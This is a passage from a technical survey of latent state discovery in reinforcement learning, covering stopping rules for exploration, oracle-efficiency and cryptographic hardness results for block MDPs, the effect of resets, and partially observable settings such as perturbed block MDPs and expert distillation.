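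A learner may not notice when PCID's separability assumption fails, because two merged states form one tight cluster, just as a single state would. Steier similarly complains that Bellman completeness, which many guarantees for large state spaces assume, can rarely be checked in practice. One open problem he lists is to find guarantees whose conditions a learner can verify from data.

Nearly every camera image is new, so a learner has to judge novelty after decoding. But a decoder with a fixed set of outputs assigns every image to a state on its list, even an image from a state it has never encountered, so the agent can enter a new state without the learner adding it to the list. PCID uses regression to map observations to vectors and can start a new cluster when a vector is far from the others, but nothing guarantees that the regression will map unfamiliar observations to distant vectors.

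### When can the learner stop?

Suppose for now that the learner can recognize a new state. It could then decide when to stop by estimating the probability that the next episode ends in one. The Good–Turing estimator, from the 1950s, divides the number of states that have appeared exactly once by the number of episodes. If three final states have appeared exactly once in 10,000 episodes, the estimated probability that the next episode ends in a new state is 0.0003.

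*Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) extended this idea to a single long trajectory, where each state depends on the one before. The expected error of its estimator shrinks roughly as $T_{\text{mix}}/n$, even if the number of possible states is much larger than $n$. Here $n$ is the length of the trajectory and $T_{\text{mix}}$ is the number of steps before the starting state has little effect on the current one.

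These estimates apply only to the policy that produced the data. After 10,000 random episodes in the 20-level lock, the agent has probably seen no state at level 20 except the trap, so the Good–Turing estimate for that level is zero. This is almost right for random play, but another policy reaches an unseen state at that level in every episode.

To turn the estimate into a bound for all policies, the learner has to multiply it by up to $4^{19}$, or about 275 billion, because a policy can favour one sequence of 19 actions that random play rarely tries. If the learner explores with a complete cover of level 19 instead, the factor is only 12. Suppose it runs 300,000 fresh episodes this way and finds nothing new. Then, with 95% confidence, the unseen states at level 20 have a total probability of at most 0.00001 under this exploration, and at most 0.00012 under any policy.

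Software testers have a similar problem with fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) explains that the decision to stop depends on how much of the code is reachable, which nobody can determine in advance for real programs. Testers therefore borrow methods that ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species.

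Experience with these methods in fuzzing suggests caution in reinforcement learning. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which code coverage grew logarithmically, so each doubling of the running time added about the same amount of coverage. With such growth, a long period with few discoveries is weak evidence that the search is complete. The paper also cites evidence that existing methods significantly underestimate the risk of undiscovered bugs in greybox fuzzing, where the tool uses feedback from earlier inputs to choose later ones. An exploring agent similarly uses what it has observed to choose later actions.

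A stopping rule can cover all policies if the learner tracks how wrong its model might be along every route. Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*, do this for visible states with an algorithm called RF-UCRL. For each step, state and action, it computes an error bound

$$E_h(s,a) = \min\left\{H-h,\ (H-h)\sqrt{\frac{2\beta}{n_h(s,a)}} + \sum_{s'} \hat p_h(s' \mid s,a)\max_b E_{h+1}(s',b)\right\}.$$

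Here $n_h(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent has tried the action, $\hat p_h$ is the estimated transition probability, and $\beta$ sets the confidence level. An untried action gets the largest possible error, $H-h$. The agent always takes the action with the largest error bound, and it stops when the bound in the starting state is at most $\varepsilon/2$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's estimate of every policy's value is then accurate to within $\varepsilon/2$ for every reward function.

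This gives a stronger completeness certificate than a policy cover. After the run, we can define a reward of 1 for every step at which the agent is in a state it never visited at that step during the run. The guarantee holds for this reward too. In the learned model, a policy can earn this reward only by taking an untried action, and the stopping rule limits the policy's value in that model to $\varepsilon/2$. Its true value is then at most $\varepsilon$, so no policy enters unvisited states with a total probability above $\varepsilon$. This bound has no factor of $S$ because the reward counts all the missing states together.

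RF-UCRL needs far more episodes than finding the states requires, because it also has to estimate values accurately. In the 20-level lock with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the agent must take each of the four opening actions about 12 million times before the rule can stop it. That takes 49 million episodes, while about 700 are enough to visit every state.

*Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) proved that, in the worst case, any algorithm needs on the order of $S^2AH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to give a guarantee for all rewards when transitions can differ from step to step. The best known algorithms match this bound up to logarithmic factors. To use RF-UCRL's rule, the learner must also know the number of states, because $\beta$ depends on $S$.

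*Layered State Discovery for Incremental Autonomous Exploration* (Chen, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that can stop without knowing $S$. An earlier algorithm, in *Improved Sample Complexity for Incremental Autonomous Exploration in MDPs* (2020), needed an upper bound on $S$. In the 2023 paper, the agent sees the state and can return to the start at any time. The user chooses a radius $L$, and the targets are all states that the agent can reach within $L$ steps on average by passing only through other targets.

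The algorithm repeatedly tries every action in every known state and collects the new states it finds as candidates. For each candidate, it computes the shortest distance from the start that is consistent with the data. If this distance is at most $L$, it tests a policy for reaching the state and keeps the state if the policy passes. It stops when no remaining candidate could be within $L$ steps and the latest round of exploration has added no states.

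This works because some action in a known state must lead to the next target with probability at least $1/L$. If all these probabilities were below $1/L$, reaching the target would take more than $L$ steps on average. The agent can therefore find it by trying each action in each known state a small multiple of $L$ times, with a logarithmic factor to cover all the states and actions. The user chooses $L$, whereas $p_{\min}$ is a property of the environment that the user would have to know. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the final set contains every target, and every state in it meets the same definition with a radius of $L(1+\varepsilon)$. The version without $S$ starts with an estimate of how many states it will find and doubles the estimate when it finds more, so it works even if the environment has infinitely many states.

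But the targets can exclude states that are easy to reach. Suppose an action leads to one of 1,000 rooms at random, and every room has a door to the same vault. An agent that knows the doors reaches the vault in two steps, but reaching any particular room takes at least 1,000 steps on average, so with $L = 100$ neither the rooms nor the vault are targets. Chen and colleagues explain that finding every state reachable within $L$ steps by any route can take exponentially many samples.

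### Returning to earlier observations

Some simulators let the agent return to any observation it has seen before and try another action there. Rohatgi and Foster study this kind of access in block MDPs. These resets make a sequence of unlikely transitions much easier to explore. Suppose a state lies behind five transitions that each have probability 0.1, so even the best policy reaches it only about once in 100,000 episodes. Ruling it out takes about 300,000 episodes if every episode begins at the initial state. With resets, the agent needs to make each transition only once. If it tries each of four actions 44 times at every stage, it finds the state within 880 tries with 95% confidence. Resets don't help with a single transition of probability 0.0001, which still takes about 30,000 tries.

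Resets also make it easier to detect merged states. An image that appears once normally gives the learner only one example of what can happen next, but a learner that can reset to that image can repeat every action from it and see many possible results. If two images have the same decoded state but different distributions of results after the same action, the decoder has merged two states. Comparing the results requires a way to recognize the next states, so the learner still has to generalize between observations.

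Rohatgi and Foster's reset algorithm, PCR, stores a set of observations from one level and tries every action from each. It then learns to predict which stored observation and action led to a new observation. Like PCID's backward vectors, these predictions group the new observations by how the agent reached them.

PCR still needs $S$ as an input, as does PCE, an algorithm for agents without resets. Both algorithms run $SH$ rounds and use policies from earlier rounds to explore in later ones. Neither has a test for whether a round has found every state, so both run all the rounds and combine the policies at the end.

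## How much computation does latent state discovery need?

The bounds so far cover the number of episodes but not the time needed to process the data. The amount of data needed to pick the right decoder grows with $\log|\Phi|$, but a learner that tests the candidates one by one needs time proportional to $|\Phi|$.

For example, suppose each observation is a string of 100 bits, and the latent state is 1 if an odd number of the bits in certain secret positions are 1. There are $2^{100}$ possible sets of positions, so $\log|\Phi|$ is only about 69. Suppose the learner also gets a label for each string, and 40% of the labels are wrong. The right set then disagrees with 40% of the labels and every other set with about half. By the union bound, about 14,600 labelled strings are enough to find the right set with 95% confidence. But testing every set at a billion per second would take 40 trillion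 years.

If all the labels were correct, the learner could find the positions almost instantly by solving a system of linear equations. This method fails when some labels are wrong. That version of the problem is known as learning parity with noise, and cryptographers have built encryption schemes on its apparent difficulty.

### Efficiency with a regression oracle

Some decoder classes are hard even for supervised learning, so no exploration algorithm can be fast for all of them. Theorists therefore often assume that the learner can call a supervised-learning routine, called an oracle. An algorithm is oracle-efficient if it runs in polynomial time when each oracle call is counted as taking only the time needed to read the data.

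In *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi complain that almost every new algorithm for block MDPs uses a different set of oracles. HOMER needs regression on pairs of observations and a classifier for choosing actions, while BRIEE needs a solver for a min-max problem over decoders and test functions. Calling both algorithms oracle-efficient doesn't tell us which one needs stronger oracles. Rohatgi and Foster therefore looked for the weakest oracle that suffices, and compared two kinds of regression.

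In one-context regression, the data are pairs $(x, y)$, where the label $y$ depends on the observation only through its latent state:

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid x] = f(\phi_\star(x)).$$

The oracle must return a function close to $f(\phi_\star(x))$ in mean squared error, without access to $f$ or $\phi_\star$. For example, the agent might follow a fixed policy from level 15 of the combination lock to the end, with $y = 1$ if it gets a reward. The oracle then learns to predict the chance of a reward from the observation at level 15.

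In two-context regression, the label depends on the latent states of two observations:

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid x_1, x_2] = f(\phi_\star(x_1), \phi_\star(x_2)).$$

HOMER's task of telling real transitions from imposters is an example. In the earlier environment with states $u$, $v$, $y$ and $z$, the best prediction after action 1 in $u$ is 0.64 if the next observation comes from $y$ and 0.17 if it comes from $z$. Both values change if action 1 is taken in $v$ instead, so the oracle needs the observations from before and after the action.

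The oracle may return any function in either case. MusIK and BRIEE need stronger oracles, which must return a decoder from $\Phi$. Both kinds of regression need little data, since $f$ is a table with at most $S^2$ entries, but they differ in how hard they are to compute.

### Why one-context regression is not enough

Exploration is at least as hard as one-context regression, because an exploration algorithm can solve regression problems. Suppose the agent sees an observation $x$ and its action is a guess $a$, between 0 and 1, of the label $y$. It then moves to a "win" state with probability $1-(a-y)^2$. A policy that reaches this state as often as possible has to guess $f(\phi_\star(x))$, so it is a good predictor.

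One-context regression is enough for exploration if episodes have only one step, if existing data cover the whole environment, or if transitions are deterministic. With deterministic transitions, the agent can use its own actions as labels. If two actions lead to different latent states, a function that predicts the action from the next observation tells those states apart. PCID uses a similar trick, which works for random transitions because of its separability margin.

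Golowich and colleagues designed an environment where actions are useless as labels for the latent state. At each step, the latent state contains a fresh random bit, which the agent tries to match with its action, and a count of the matches so far. An agent that can decode the bit can match it every time, but any fixed sequence of 20 actions matches every bit only about once in a million episodes. All such sequences lead to the same distribution over latent states, so knowing which one the agent played gives no information about the state.

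They used this idea to prove that a one-context oracle is not enough in general, even for finding a good policy for a known reward. In their construction, the decoder is a cipher. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, an algorithm needs either exponential time or an oracle with exponentially small error. Any labels the algorithm can compute quickly are almost unrelated to the latent state, so the best prediction of them is nearly constant, and the algorithm could produce it without the oracle.

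This result doesn't prove that exploration is harder than prediction, because predicting through the cipher is just as intractable. Proving that requires a decoder class for which prediction is hard and exploration is even harder, which Golowich and colleagues built from noisy parity.

A small version has two steps. The first latent state is a random bit $b$, the action $a$ is also a bit, and the next latent state is $b + a$, where $1 + 1 = 0$. An observation from state $b$ has three parts:

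- a random string $u$;
- a masked bit, which is the parity of $u$ in the secret positions, plus $b$, plus a noise bit that is 0 with probability $1/2 + \delta$;
- an encrypted copy of $b$, which anyone who knows the secret positions can decrypt.

The encrypted copy is what makes this a block MDP, up to a tiny decryption error that the proof removes.

Suppose $\delta = 0.01$. In supervised learning with correct labels, the learner can subtract $b$ from the masked bit and get the parity of $u$ right 51% of the time. An exploring agent has no labels, but the two observations in an episode depend on the same $b$. If it adds their masked bits and subtracts its action, $b$ cancels and leaves the parity of the two strings combined. But this also adds their noise bits, so the result is correct only with probability $1/2 + 2\delta^2$, or 50.02%.

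The advantage over a coin flip is 50 times smaller, so the agent needs about 2,500 times as much data, which is only a polynomial increase. The theorem assumes that computing time grows faster than any polynomial in $1/\delta$ at extreme noise levels.

The proof chains these steps together. If exploration were never more than polynomially harder than regression, an algorithm for parity with advantage $\delta$ would give one for roughly $\delta^2$, which would give one for $\delta^4$, and so on. Starting from a noise level that known algorithms can handle, this would soon produce an algorithm faster than is assumed possible. Exploration must therefore be more than polynomially harder than regression at some step.

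In the two-step version, even random play reaches each state half the time, so the separation applies only to policy covers that must reach each state almost as often as possible. The full theorem combines parity with the counting environment and also applies to the weaker, relative kind of policy cover. For any constant $C$, there is a family of block MDPs where exploration needs at least $(HAS\log|\Phi|)^C$ times as much time as regression, if the two algorithms use comparable numbers of samples.

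This theorem applies only to exploration without rewards, and its regression algorithm works only on observations that an agent could collect in these environments. Regression is also very slow here, and Golowich and colleagues can't rule out that exploration always takes at most the square of the time regression takes.

### Two-context regression is enough

Rohatgi and Foster proved that a two-context oracle is enough for exploration in every block MDP. Their algorithm, PCE, simplifies HOMER's oracles and removes its minimum reachability assumption. Given policies for the first $h$ levels, it finds policies for level $h+1$ as follows:

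1. For each action, the agent collects real and imposter transitions, and the oracle learns to tell them apart.
2. PCE stores a set of test observations from level $h$. It describes each new observation at level $h+1$ by a list of predictions, one for each test observation and action. Observations from the same latent state have nearly the same list.
3. PCE picks new observations as cluster centres and skips any whose list is close to that of an earlier centre.
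4. For each centre, PCE trains a policy with an internal reward that is highest for observations whose lists match the centre's. This takes only one-context regression, which a two-context oracle can also do.

Without minimum reachability, the internal rewards can be wrong. The oracle keeps the average error low but may make large errors on a state that rarely appears in the data. A policy can then collect a high reward by visiting that state instead of its target. MusIK's argument for ignoring rare states doesn't cover this case, because the wrong rewards may lead a policy to a state that the analysis ignores.

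PCE uses these mistakes to make progress. If a policy goes wrong because it visits a neglected state often enough to matter, the agent now has a policy for reaching that state. PCE stores all the policies it has trained and restarts from level 1, using stored policies in half of the new episodes. The state is then no longer neglected, so it can't cause the same problem again.

Every round therefore either produces a good policy cover or discovers a neglected state at some level. There are only $SH$ pairs of state and level, where $S$ is the number of states per level, so at least one of PCE's $SH$ rounds must produce a good cover. The combined output includes that cover. For the 20-level lock with three states per level, PCE needs 60 rounds and up to 3,600 policies.

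### Why exploration can't avoid two-context regression

Rohatgi and Foster showed how to solve any two-context regression problem with an exploration algorithm, so exploration cannot be done with a weaker oracle.

The idea is to turn the regression data into a simulated environment with two steps. Each data point $(x_1, x_2, y)$ provides one episode:

1. The agent sees $x_1$ and chooses a guess $a$ between 0 and 1.
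2. With probability $1-(a-y)^2$, it sees $x_2$. Otherwise, it sees a special failure observation.

To reach a latent state $s$ as often as possible, the agent has to guess the label well whenever $x_2$ comes from $s$. For instance, suppose $x_1$ comes from $u$ and the labels are those in HOMER's task for action 1. A policy aiming for the state $y$ should guess 0.64, and one aiming for $z$ should guess 0.17. When $x_2$ comes from $y$, the first guess gets the agent there 77% of the time, and the second 54%.

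A policy cover contains a good policy for every latent state, and each policy is a predictor for one possible state of $x_2$. The reduction must still choose the right policy when $x_2$ comes without its latent state. For each policy $\pi$, it computes the squared error $(\pi(x_1)-y)^2$ on fresh data and uses one-context regression to predict that error from $x_2$. The exploration algorithm can do this regression too, through the guessing game described earlier. For a new pair, the final predictor picks the policy with the lowest predicted error for $x_2$ and returns that policy's guess for $x_1$.

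The reduction works for any decoder class that includes two extra states that the agent always recognizes, such as the failure state. Rohatgi and Foster call this a mild condition. Unlike the cryptographic separation, the result doesn't depend on a specially built class or an unproved assumption. But the result requires policies that reach each state almost as often as possible. Rohatgi and Foster leave open whether a weaker oracle might be enough for a relative policy cover, or for maximizing a single known reward.

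### What resets change

The simulated environment's one restriction is that the agent can't return to $x_1$ and get a new $x_2$, because each $x_1$ in the data comes with only one $x_2$. If the real environment allows such resets, the argument for two-context regression no longer applies.

Rohatgi and Foster proved that one-context regression is then enough. Their algorithm PCR follows the same plan as PCE, but it predicts which stored observation and action led to a new observation instead of comparing real and imposter transitions. It trains a separate predictor for each combination of stored observation and action, so each predictor needs only the new observation as input. Training requires many examples of what follows each stored observation, which the agent can collect only by resetting to that observation.

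Suppose PCR stores one observation from $u$ and one from $v$. For a new observation from $y$, the four predictions are 0.45, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.05, the same as the backward vector in the PCID example. But PCID needs a decoder for the previous level to produce its labels, and PCR only needs a record of which stored observation it used.

The two-step parity environment shows how much this can help. The learner stores two initial observations and repeatedly takes action 0 from each. Half the time, the two observations have different latent states, and which one the learner started from then perfectly labels the next latent state. With $\delta = 0.01$, the learner gets parities that are correct 51% of the time instead of 50.02%.

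Resets can therefore save computing time as well as tries. Rohatgi and Foster describe this as the first provable computational benefit of resets, although it depends on the cryptographic separation. They also proved that one-context regression without label noise is necessary when resets are available, so the oracle cannot be much weaker.

### A neural network as the oracle

In practice, the oracle would usually be a neural network. Steier contrasts this with linear models, where the oracle is ridge regression, which takes little compute and has a convex objective. Training a neural network means running gradient descent on a nonconvex loss, which often works but has no worst-case guarantee.

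The theorem for PCE guarantees a policy cover only if the network solves every regression problem accurately enough. For the 20-level lock, PCE involves 4,560 two-context problems (60 rounds × 19 transitions between levels × 4 actions), and training the policies adds many more. The data also change from round to round as the policies change, so success on one problem doesn't guarantee success on the next.

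The required accuracy is also extremely high. For the lock with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the conditions in the proof require a mean squared error of about $10^{-720}$. The analysis is loose, so this number is probably a poor guide to what PCE needs in practice. But no network will reach that error, so the theorem's guarantee can't apply to an actual run.

Even a much looser requirement would be hard to check. As with PCID, the lowest achievable prediction error is unknown, and the learner may fail to detect that the network has merged two latent states.

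The results show that the difficulty lies in predicting labels from pairs of observations. If a network can do this reliably, exploration adds only a polynomial amount of computation. If no efficient method can do it for some class of decoders, no efficient algorithm can explore every block MDP with a decoder from that class, though particular environments may still be easy.

Recent work looks more closely at how much computation the oracle calls themselves require. *Breaking the Computational Barrier* (2026), which studies a broader class of problems that includes block MDPs, measures computation by multiplying the number of oracle calls by the computation needed for the most accurate one. By this measure, PCE requires a great deal of computation. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Double Oracle Efficiency in Policy Optimization and Offline Estimation* (2026) warns that frequent calls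 can make oracle-based algorithms impractical. In problems with one-step episodes, the number of regression calls that existing methods need grows only as $\log\log T$ over $T$ rounds.

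## What happens when an observation does not quite determine the state?

Nearly all the guarantees so far assume decodability, but real sensors break this assumption. Noise can make a reading from one state look like a reading from another, and one object can hide another. A single image also doesn't show how fast anything is moving. *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory* (Efroni, Jin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot with a first-person camera. The robot may be able to locate itself from one image, but it also needs its velocity to decide how hard to brake.

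These failures differ in how much remembering earlier images helps. Two images in quick succession can reveal a velocity. Several noisy readings make a mistake less likely but don't rule it out. Recent images, however many there are, don't show what is inside a box that closed an hour ago.

### Belief states

An agent that is unsure of the state can keep track of a belief state, which is the probability distribution over latent states given everything it has observed and done so far. After action $a$ and a new observation $x'$, the belief $b$ changes to

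$$b'(s') \propto q(x' \mid s') \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s).$$

The sum carries the old belief through the transition, and the emission probability $q(x' \mid s')$ then corrects it with the new observation.

In the running example, action 1 leads to $y$ with probability 0.9 from $u$ and 0.5 from $v$, and otherwise to $z$. Suppose the agent thinks $u$ and $v$ are equally likely and takes action 1. Before it looks, the probability of $y$ is 0.7. If its sensor then reports $y$, and the sensor is right 90% of the time, the probability rises to $0.63/0.66 \approx 0.95$. If the sensor reports $z$, the probability of $y$ falls to about 0.21. In a block MDP, the observation would determine the state, so the probability would become 0 or 1.

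An agent needs only its current belief to act optimally, but planning with beliefs is hard, for reasons that Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026) review in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the episode. With only three observations and four actions, there are about $10^{21}$ histories by step 20. Replacing histories with a fine grid of beliefs doesn't help in general, because the grid grows exponentially with the number of states. Exact planning is PSPACE-hard even for a known model, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

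### Using the last few frames

Many practical systems skip beliefs and give the policy the last few images, a technique called frame stacking. Efroni and colleagues turned it into a formal assumption. An environment is $L$-step decodable if some unknown decoder recovers the current state from the last $L$ observations and the actions between them:

$$s_h = \phi_\star(x_{h-L+1}, a_{h-L+1}, \ldots, a_{h-1}, x_h).$$

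A block MDP is the case $L = 1$. If there are only a few possible observations, the learner can treat each window as a state and use any algorithm for visible states. For images, Efroni and colleagues designed m-GOLF, an optimistic algorithm similar to OLIVE. Up to logarithmic factors, it needs

$$\frac{H^2 A^L S \log|\mathcal{G}|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

rounds of $H$ episodes each. Here $\mathcal{G}$ is a class of candidate value functions, which must also contain the result of one step of backward planning from any candidate that m-GOLF considers. The bound doesn't depend on the number of observations, but every extra frame multiplies it by the number of actions. With four actions, going from one frame to four costs a factor of 64.

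Efroni and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the order of $A^L/\varepsilon^2$, so no algorithm can avoid this growth. A decoder may exist without helping the agent find the right actions. Suppose only one secret sequence of $L$ actions improves the chance of reward, and every observation before the end is blank. The agent's past actions determine whether it is still on the right path, so the state is $L$-step decodable. But the agent has to try the sequences to find out which one is right, and with four actions and $L = 10$ there are about a million of them.

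Methods for block MDPs can fail as soon as $L = 2$. OLIVE's analysis relies on the future being independent of the past once the current latent state is known. A policy that uses two frames breaks this independence because its next action also depends on the previous frame. Efroni and colleagues constructed a two-step problem in which OLIVE needs a number of samples proportional to the number of observations. They restore independence with an imagined policy that chooses the most recent actions using an earlier latent state and the observations since then, and that produces each window as often as the original policy does. The agent can't run this policy without seeing the state, so m-GOLF plays the last $L$ actions at random, which reproduces any particular sequence of actions with probability $1/A^L$.

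*Spectral Representation-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same assumption to extend its representation learning methods to windows of $L$ frames. But $L$-step decodability requires the window to determine the state with certainty. This assumption can fail when a sensor can misread any frame, since it could misread all $L$ of them.

### The perturbed block MDP

Song, Rohatgi and colleagues allow for such errors in *To Distill or Decide?* with a model called the perturbed block MDP. Its emission distribution is

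$$q(x \mid s) = (1-\rho)\,\tilde q(x \mid s) + \rho\,E(x \mid s).$$

The clean part $\tilde q$ satisfies decodability, while $E$ can be any distribution at all. With probability $\rho$, the perturbation rate, the agent may see an image that points to the wrong state. (The paper writes $\delta$ for this rate.)

Song and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. The decodability error at step $h$ is

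$$\mathbb{E}^\pi\big[1 - \max_s b_h(s)\big],$$

the chance that the agent's best guess at the state is wrong even after it has used its whole history. The belief contraction error is the average distance between the true belief and an approximate one, which starts from a uniform guess $L$ steps ago and uses only what the agent has seen and done since. It measures how much the agent loses by forgetting. The two can be very different. If the state is a fresh coin flip at every step and the camera never shows it, the best guess is wrong half the time, but remembering more frames wouldn't help.

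For the contraction error, Song and colleagues prove the bound

$$2\min\big\{1,\ \sqrt{S}\,(8\rho)^{L/2}\big\}.$$

With $S = 100$ latent states and $\rho = 0.01$, the bound is 0.128 for four frames and about 0.010 for six, on a scale where 2 means the two beliefs do not overlap. Each additional frame multiplies the bound by $\sqrt{0.08} \approx 0.28$. The bound shrinks with more frames only if $\rho$ is below 1/8, and it shrinks slowly near that limit. At $\rho = 0.1$, matching the four-frame bound for $\rho = 0.01$ takes 46 frames. An earlier bound for a wider class of problems applies up to $\rho = 1/2$, but the improvement it guarantees per frame is less than one part in a trillion, however small $\rho$ is.

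A new frame does not always bring the two beliefs closer by a factor that depends on $\rho$, so the most natural proof of such a bound fails. Suppose there are two states and the sensor is right 99% of the time. The true belief gives the first state a probability of 1, but the approximate belief gives it only 0.01%. One correct reading raises this to about 1%, so the beliefs are still almost as far apart as before. The second correct reading raises it to 50%, and the third to 99%. However, the first reading does make the ratio between the two beliefs about a hundred times smaller. Song and colleagues therefore track the distance multiplied by the largest ratio, and show that the square root of this product shrinks by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{8\rho}$ per frame on average. The bound contains $\sqrt{S}$ because a uniform guess gives every state a probability of $1/S$, so the ratio starts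 at no more than $S$.

A short window works only if the effect of a wrong starting belief fades, which is called filter stability. *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (2026) points out that important information could otherwise lie arbitrarily far in the past. The perturbed block MDP guarantees fading by assuming that misleading frames occur independently. At $\rho = 0.01$, the chance of four misleading frames in a row is one in 100 million. But if a pillar also blocked the camera 1% of the time, for ten frames at a stretch, about 0.7% of four-frame windows would show only the pillar.

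The model doesn't suit observations that omit velocity either. Two states that differ only in velocity produce the same images, and splitting those images into two separate clean blocks requires $\rho$ to be at least 1/2. Before using the model, a designer would have to stack enough frames to show the velocity.

The model's most important omission for latent state discovery is representation learning, which Song and colleagues leave out to isolate the effects of partial observability. They prove a learning guarantee in which the loss of value shrinks as $(8\rho)^{L/3}$, but the running time grows as $(XA/\rho)^{O(L)}$, where $X$ is the number of possible observations. Ten-by-ten images in pure black and white have $2^{400}$ possible windows of four frames, even before counting actions. The theory describes how much memory an agent needs if it can already interpret its images.

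### Deterministic and random dynamics

Whether the decodability error shrinks over an episode depends on how the latent state moves. Suppose a hidden bit never changes and the sensor misreads it 1% of the time. One reading is wrong 1% of the time, a majority vote over three readings about 0.03% of the time, and a vote over five about 0.001% of the time. Deterministic transitions preserve this progress, because they move the belief from state to state without spreading it out. Song and colleagues prove that the error at step $h$ is then at most

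$$\min\big\{\rho,\ (1728\rho)^{(h-1)/6}\big\}.$$

This guarantees shrinkage only when $\rho$ is below 1/1728, or about 0.06%. At $\rho = 0.0001$, the second term falls below $\rho$ at step 33 and reaches about $2 \times 10^{-8}$ by step 61. At $\rho = 0.01$, the theorem guarantees only that the error stays below 1%, although the voting example suggests that it can fall much further.

When transitions are random, earlier frames can be useless for identifying the current state. In Song and colleagues' example, the latent state is a new random bit at every step, the sensor misreads it with probability $\rho$, and the agent should choose the action that matches it. A policy that observes the bit is always right, while one that observes only the sensor reading matches all $H$ bits in an episode with probability $(1-\rho)^H$, which is 37% for $\rho = 0.01$ and $H = 100$. When $\rho H$ is small,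 the proportion of episodes with a mistake is about $\rho H$, and remembering earlier readings does not reduce it.

How much these mistakes reduce the agent's total reward depends on how reward is assigned. In the original example, each match earns $1/H$, so the agent loses only 1% of the total. If it earned a reward only for an episode with no mistakes, as in a combination lock, it would lose 63%.

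This matters for expert distillation, a common way to train robots. The designer first trains an expert that sees the latent state in a simulator, then trains a second policy to copy the expert's actions from observations alone. For deterministic transitions, Song and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the copy's loss relative to the expert is at most on the order of $\rho$, plus $2H\sqrt{S}(8\rho)^{L/2}$ for the limited window. The first term's constant in the proof is in the thousands, so the bound is informative only when $\rho$ is very small. When transitions are random, the copy may never act like the expert, however many frames it uses.

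A copy can also be worse than a policy learned from rewards, because an expert never has to deal with uncertainty. In a classic problem, a tiger waits behind one of two doors and the agent can listen before opening one. An expert that sees the tiger has no reason to listen, so the copy never learns to listen.

### The locomotion experiments

Song and colleagues compared the two approaches by training a simulated two-legged walker, humanoid and dog to move using camera images. They first trained networks to predict the full state from up to five frames. The networks' errors were large in the first few steps and smaller later. For one of the tasks, the paper lists the quantities that were hardest to predict, which were mostly the angular velocities of limbs. The error was 0.82 for the left ankle's angular velocity and 0.006 for the left elbow's angle, on a scale where always guessing the average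 scores about 1. These results suggest that the images don't determine the state, but they don't prove it, because the networks may have been too weak and weren't given past actions.

When the simulator was deterministic, copying an expert online worked best on all three tasks and took less computing time than ordinary reinforcement learning. In online copying, the copy acts and the expert labels the situations the copy reaches. Copying recordings of the expert worked well for the walker but poorly for the humanoid and the dog.

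The researchers then added random noise to the motors of the humanoid and the dog. Extra frames didn't help the copies but sometimes helped reinforcement learning, and the advantage of reinforcement learning over copying generally grew with the noise. The theory predicts this pattern. A more direct check was less convincing. The researchers measured how much predictions from two to five frames differed from predictions from ten, as a stand-in for the contraction error. The difference fell only slightly with more frames, and it was largest for the dog, the task on which reinforcement learning came closest to the best result.

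Training the expert with extra motor noise can be an easy way to improve the copy. When the target environment had a moderate amount of motor noise, the best expert to copy was one trained with even more. Such an expert probably acts more similarly in similar states, so confusing those states hurts the copy less. The benefit disappeared when the target environment had no motor noise.

### Which steps of latent state discovery break

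When the states are unknown as well, PCID, the algorithm by Du and colleagues, can assign observations to the wrong state. In the running example, the backward vectors of $y$ and $z$ are 0.8 apart. Suppose that 10% of the observations from each state look exactly like observations from the other. For every image, least squares now returns a mixture of 90% of one vector and 10% of the other. The mixtures are still 0.64 apart, so PCID finds two clusters, but it puts 10% of each state's observations in the wrong one, no matter how much data it has.

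Blurred images can cause worse errors. Suppose $y$ and $z$ occasionally produce the same blurred image, with equal probability. Its vector lies halfway between the vectors for $y$ and $z$, 0.4 from each. With a clustering threshold of 0.3, PCID adds a third state that doesn't exist. With a threshold of 0.5, the result depends on which vector it picks first. If it picks the blurred one, it removes all the others too and merges $y$ and $z$. Both thresholds would have worked without the blur. When noise varies continuously, as in the Gaussian lock that gave PCID trouble, the vectors can fill the space between the clusters.

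Even if the clusters remain, the decoded states no longer form a Markov process, because earlier decoded states help predict the next one even when the current one is known. For example, suppose a robot stays in one of two equally likely rooms, A or B, and the decoder is right 90% of the time. If the current decoded room is A, the next will be A with probability 0.82. That probability rises to 0.89 if the previous decoded room was also A, and falls to 0.50 if it was B.

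The transition counts also depend on how the agent behaved while collecting them, as *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains for abstractions in general. Suppose the robot spends 99% of its time in room A. The decoder is then wrong about 92% of the time when it reports B, so the statistics for B mostly describe A. A plan based on them may fail as soon as the robot actually spends time in B. The problem is worst for rare states, because misread observations from common states can easily outnumber their own.

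Standard error bars for the counts may fail too, since they assume independent samples. *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* (2022) shows that samples are not guaranteed to be independent when the agent sees only an abstraction of the state, a problem that exact block MDPs don't have. The paper still proves guarantees for one family of algorithms, provided that the states an abstraction merges behave similarly, and the bound depends on how much they differ.

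Finally, wrong labels still carry over to the next level, but more data no longer makes them rare enough. The same happens when the decoder class lacks the true decoder.

One alternative is to learn the transition and emission probabilities and then plan with beliefs about the state. *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* (Zhang, Amin and colleagues, 2026) bounds the errors in these probabilities, up to a renaming of the states, for any model that fits the data well enough. The result does not require decodability, but it applies to a finite set of observations. It also assumes that the policy collecting the data keeps trying every action and regularly visits every state, so it does not address exploration.

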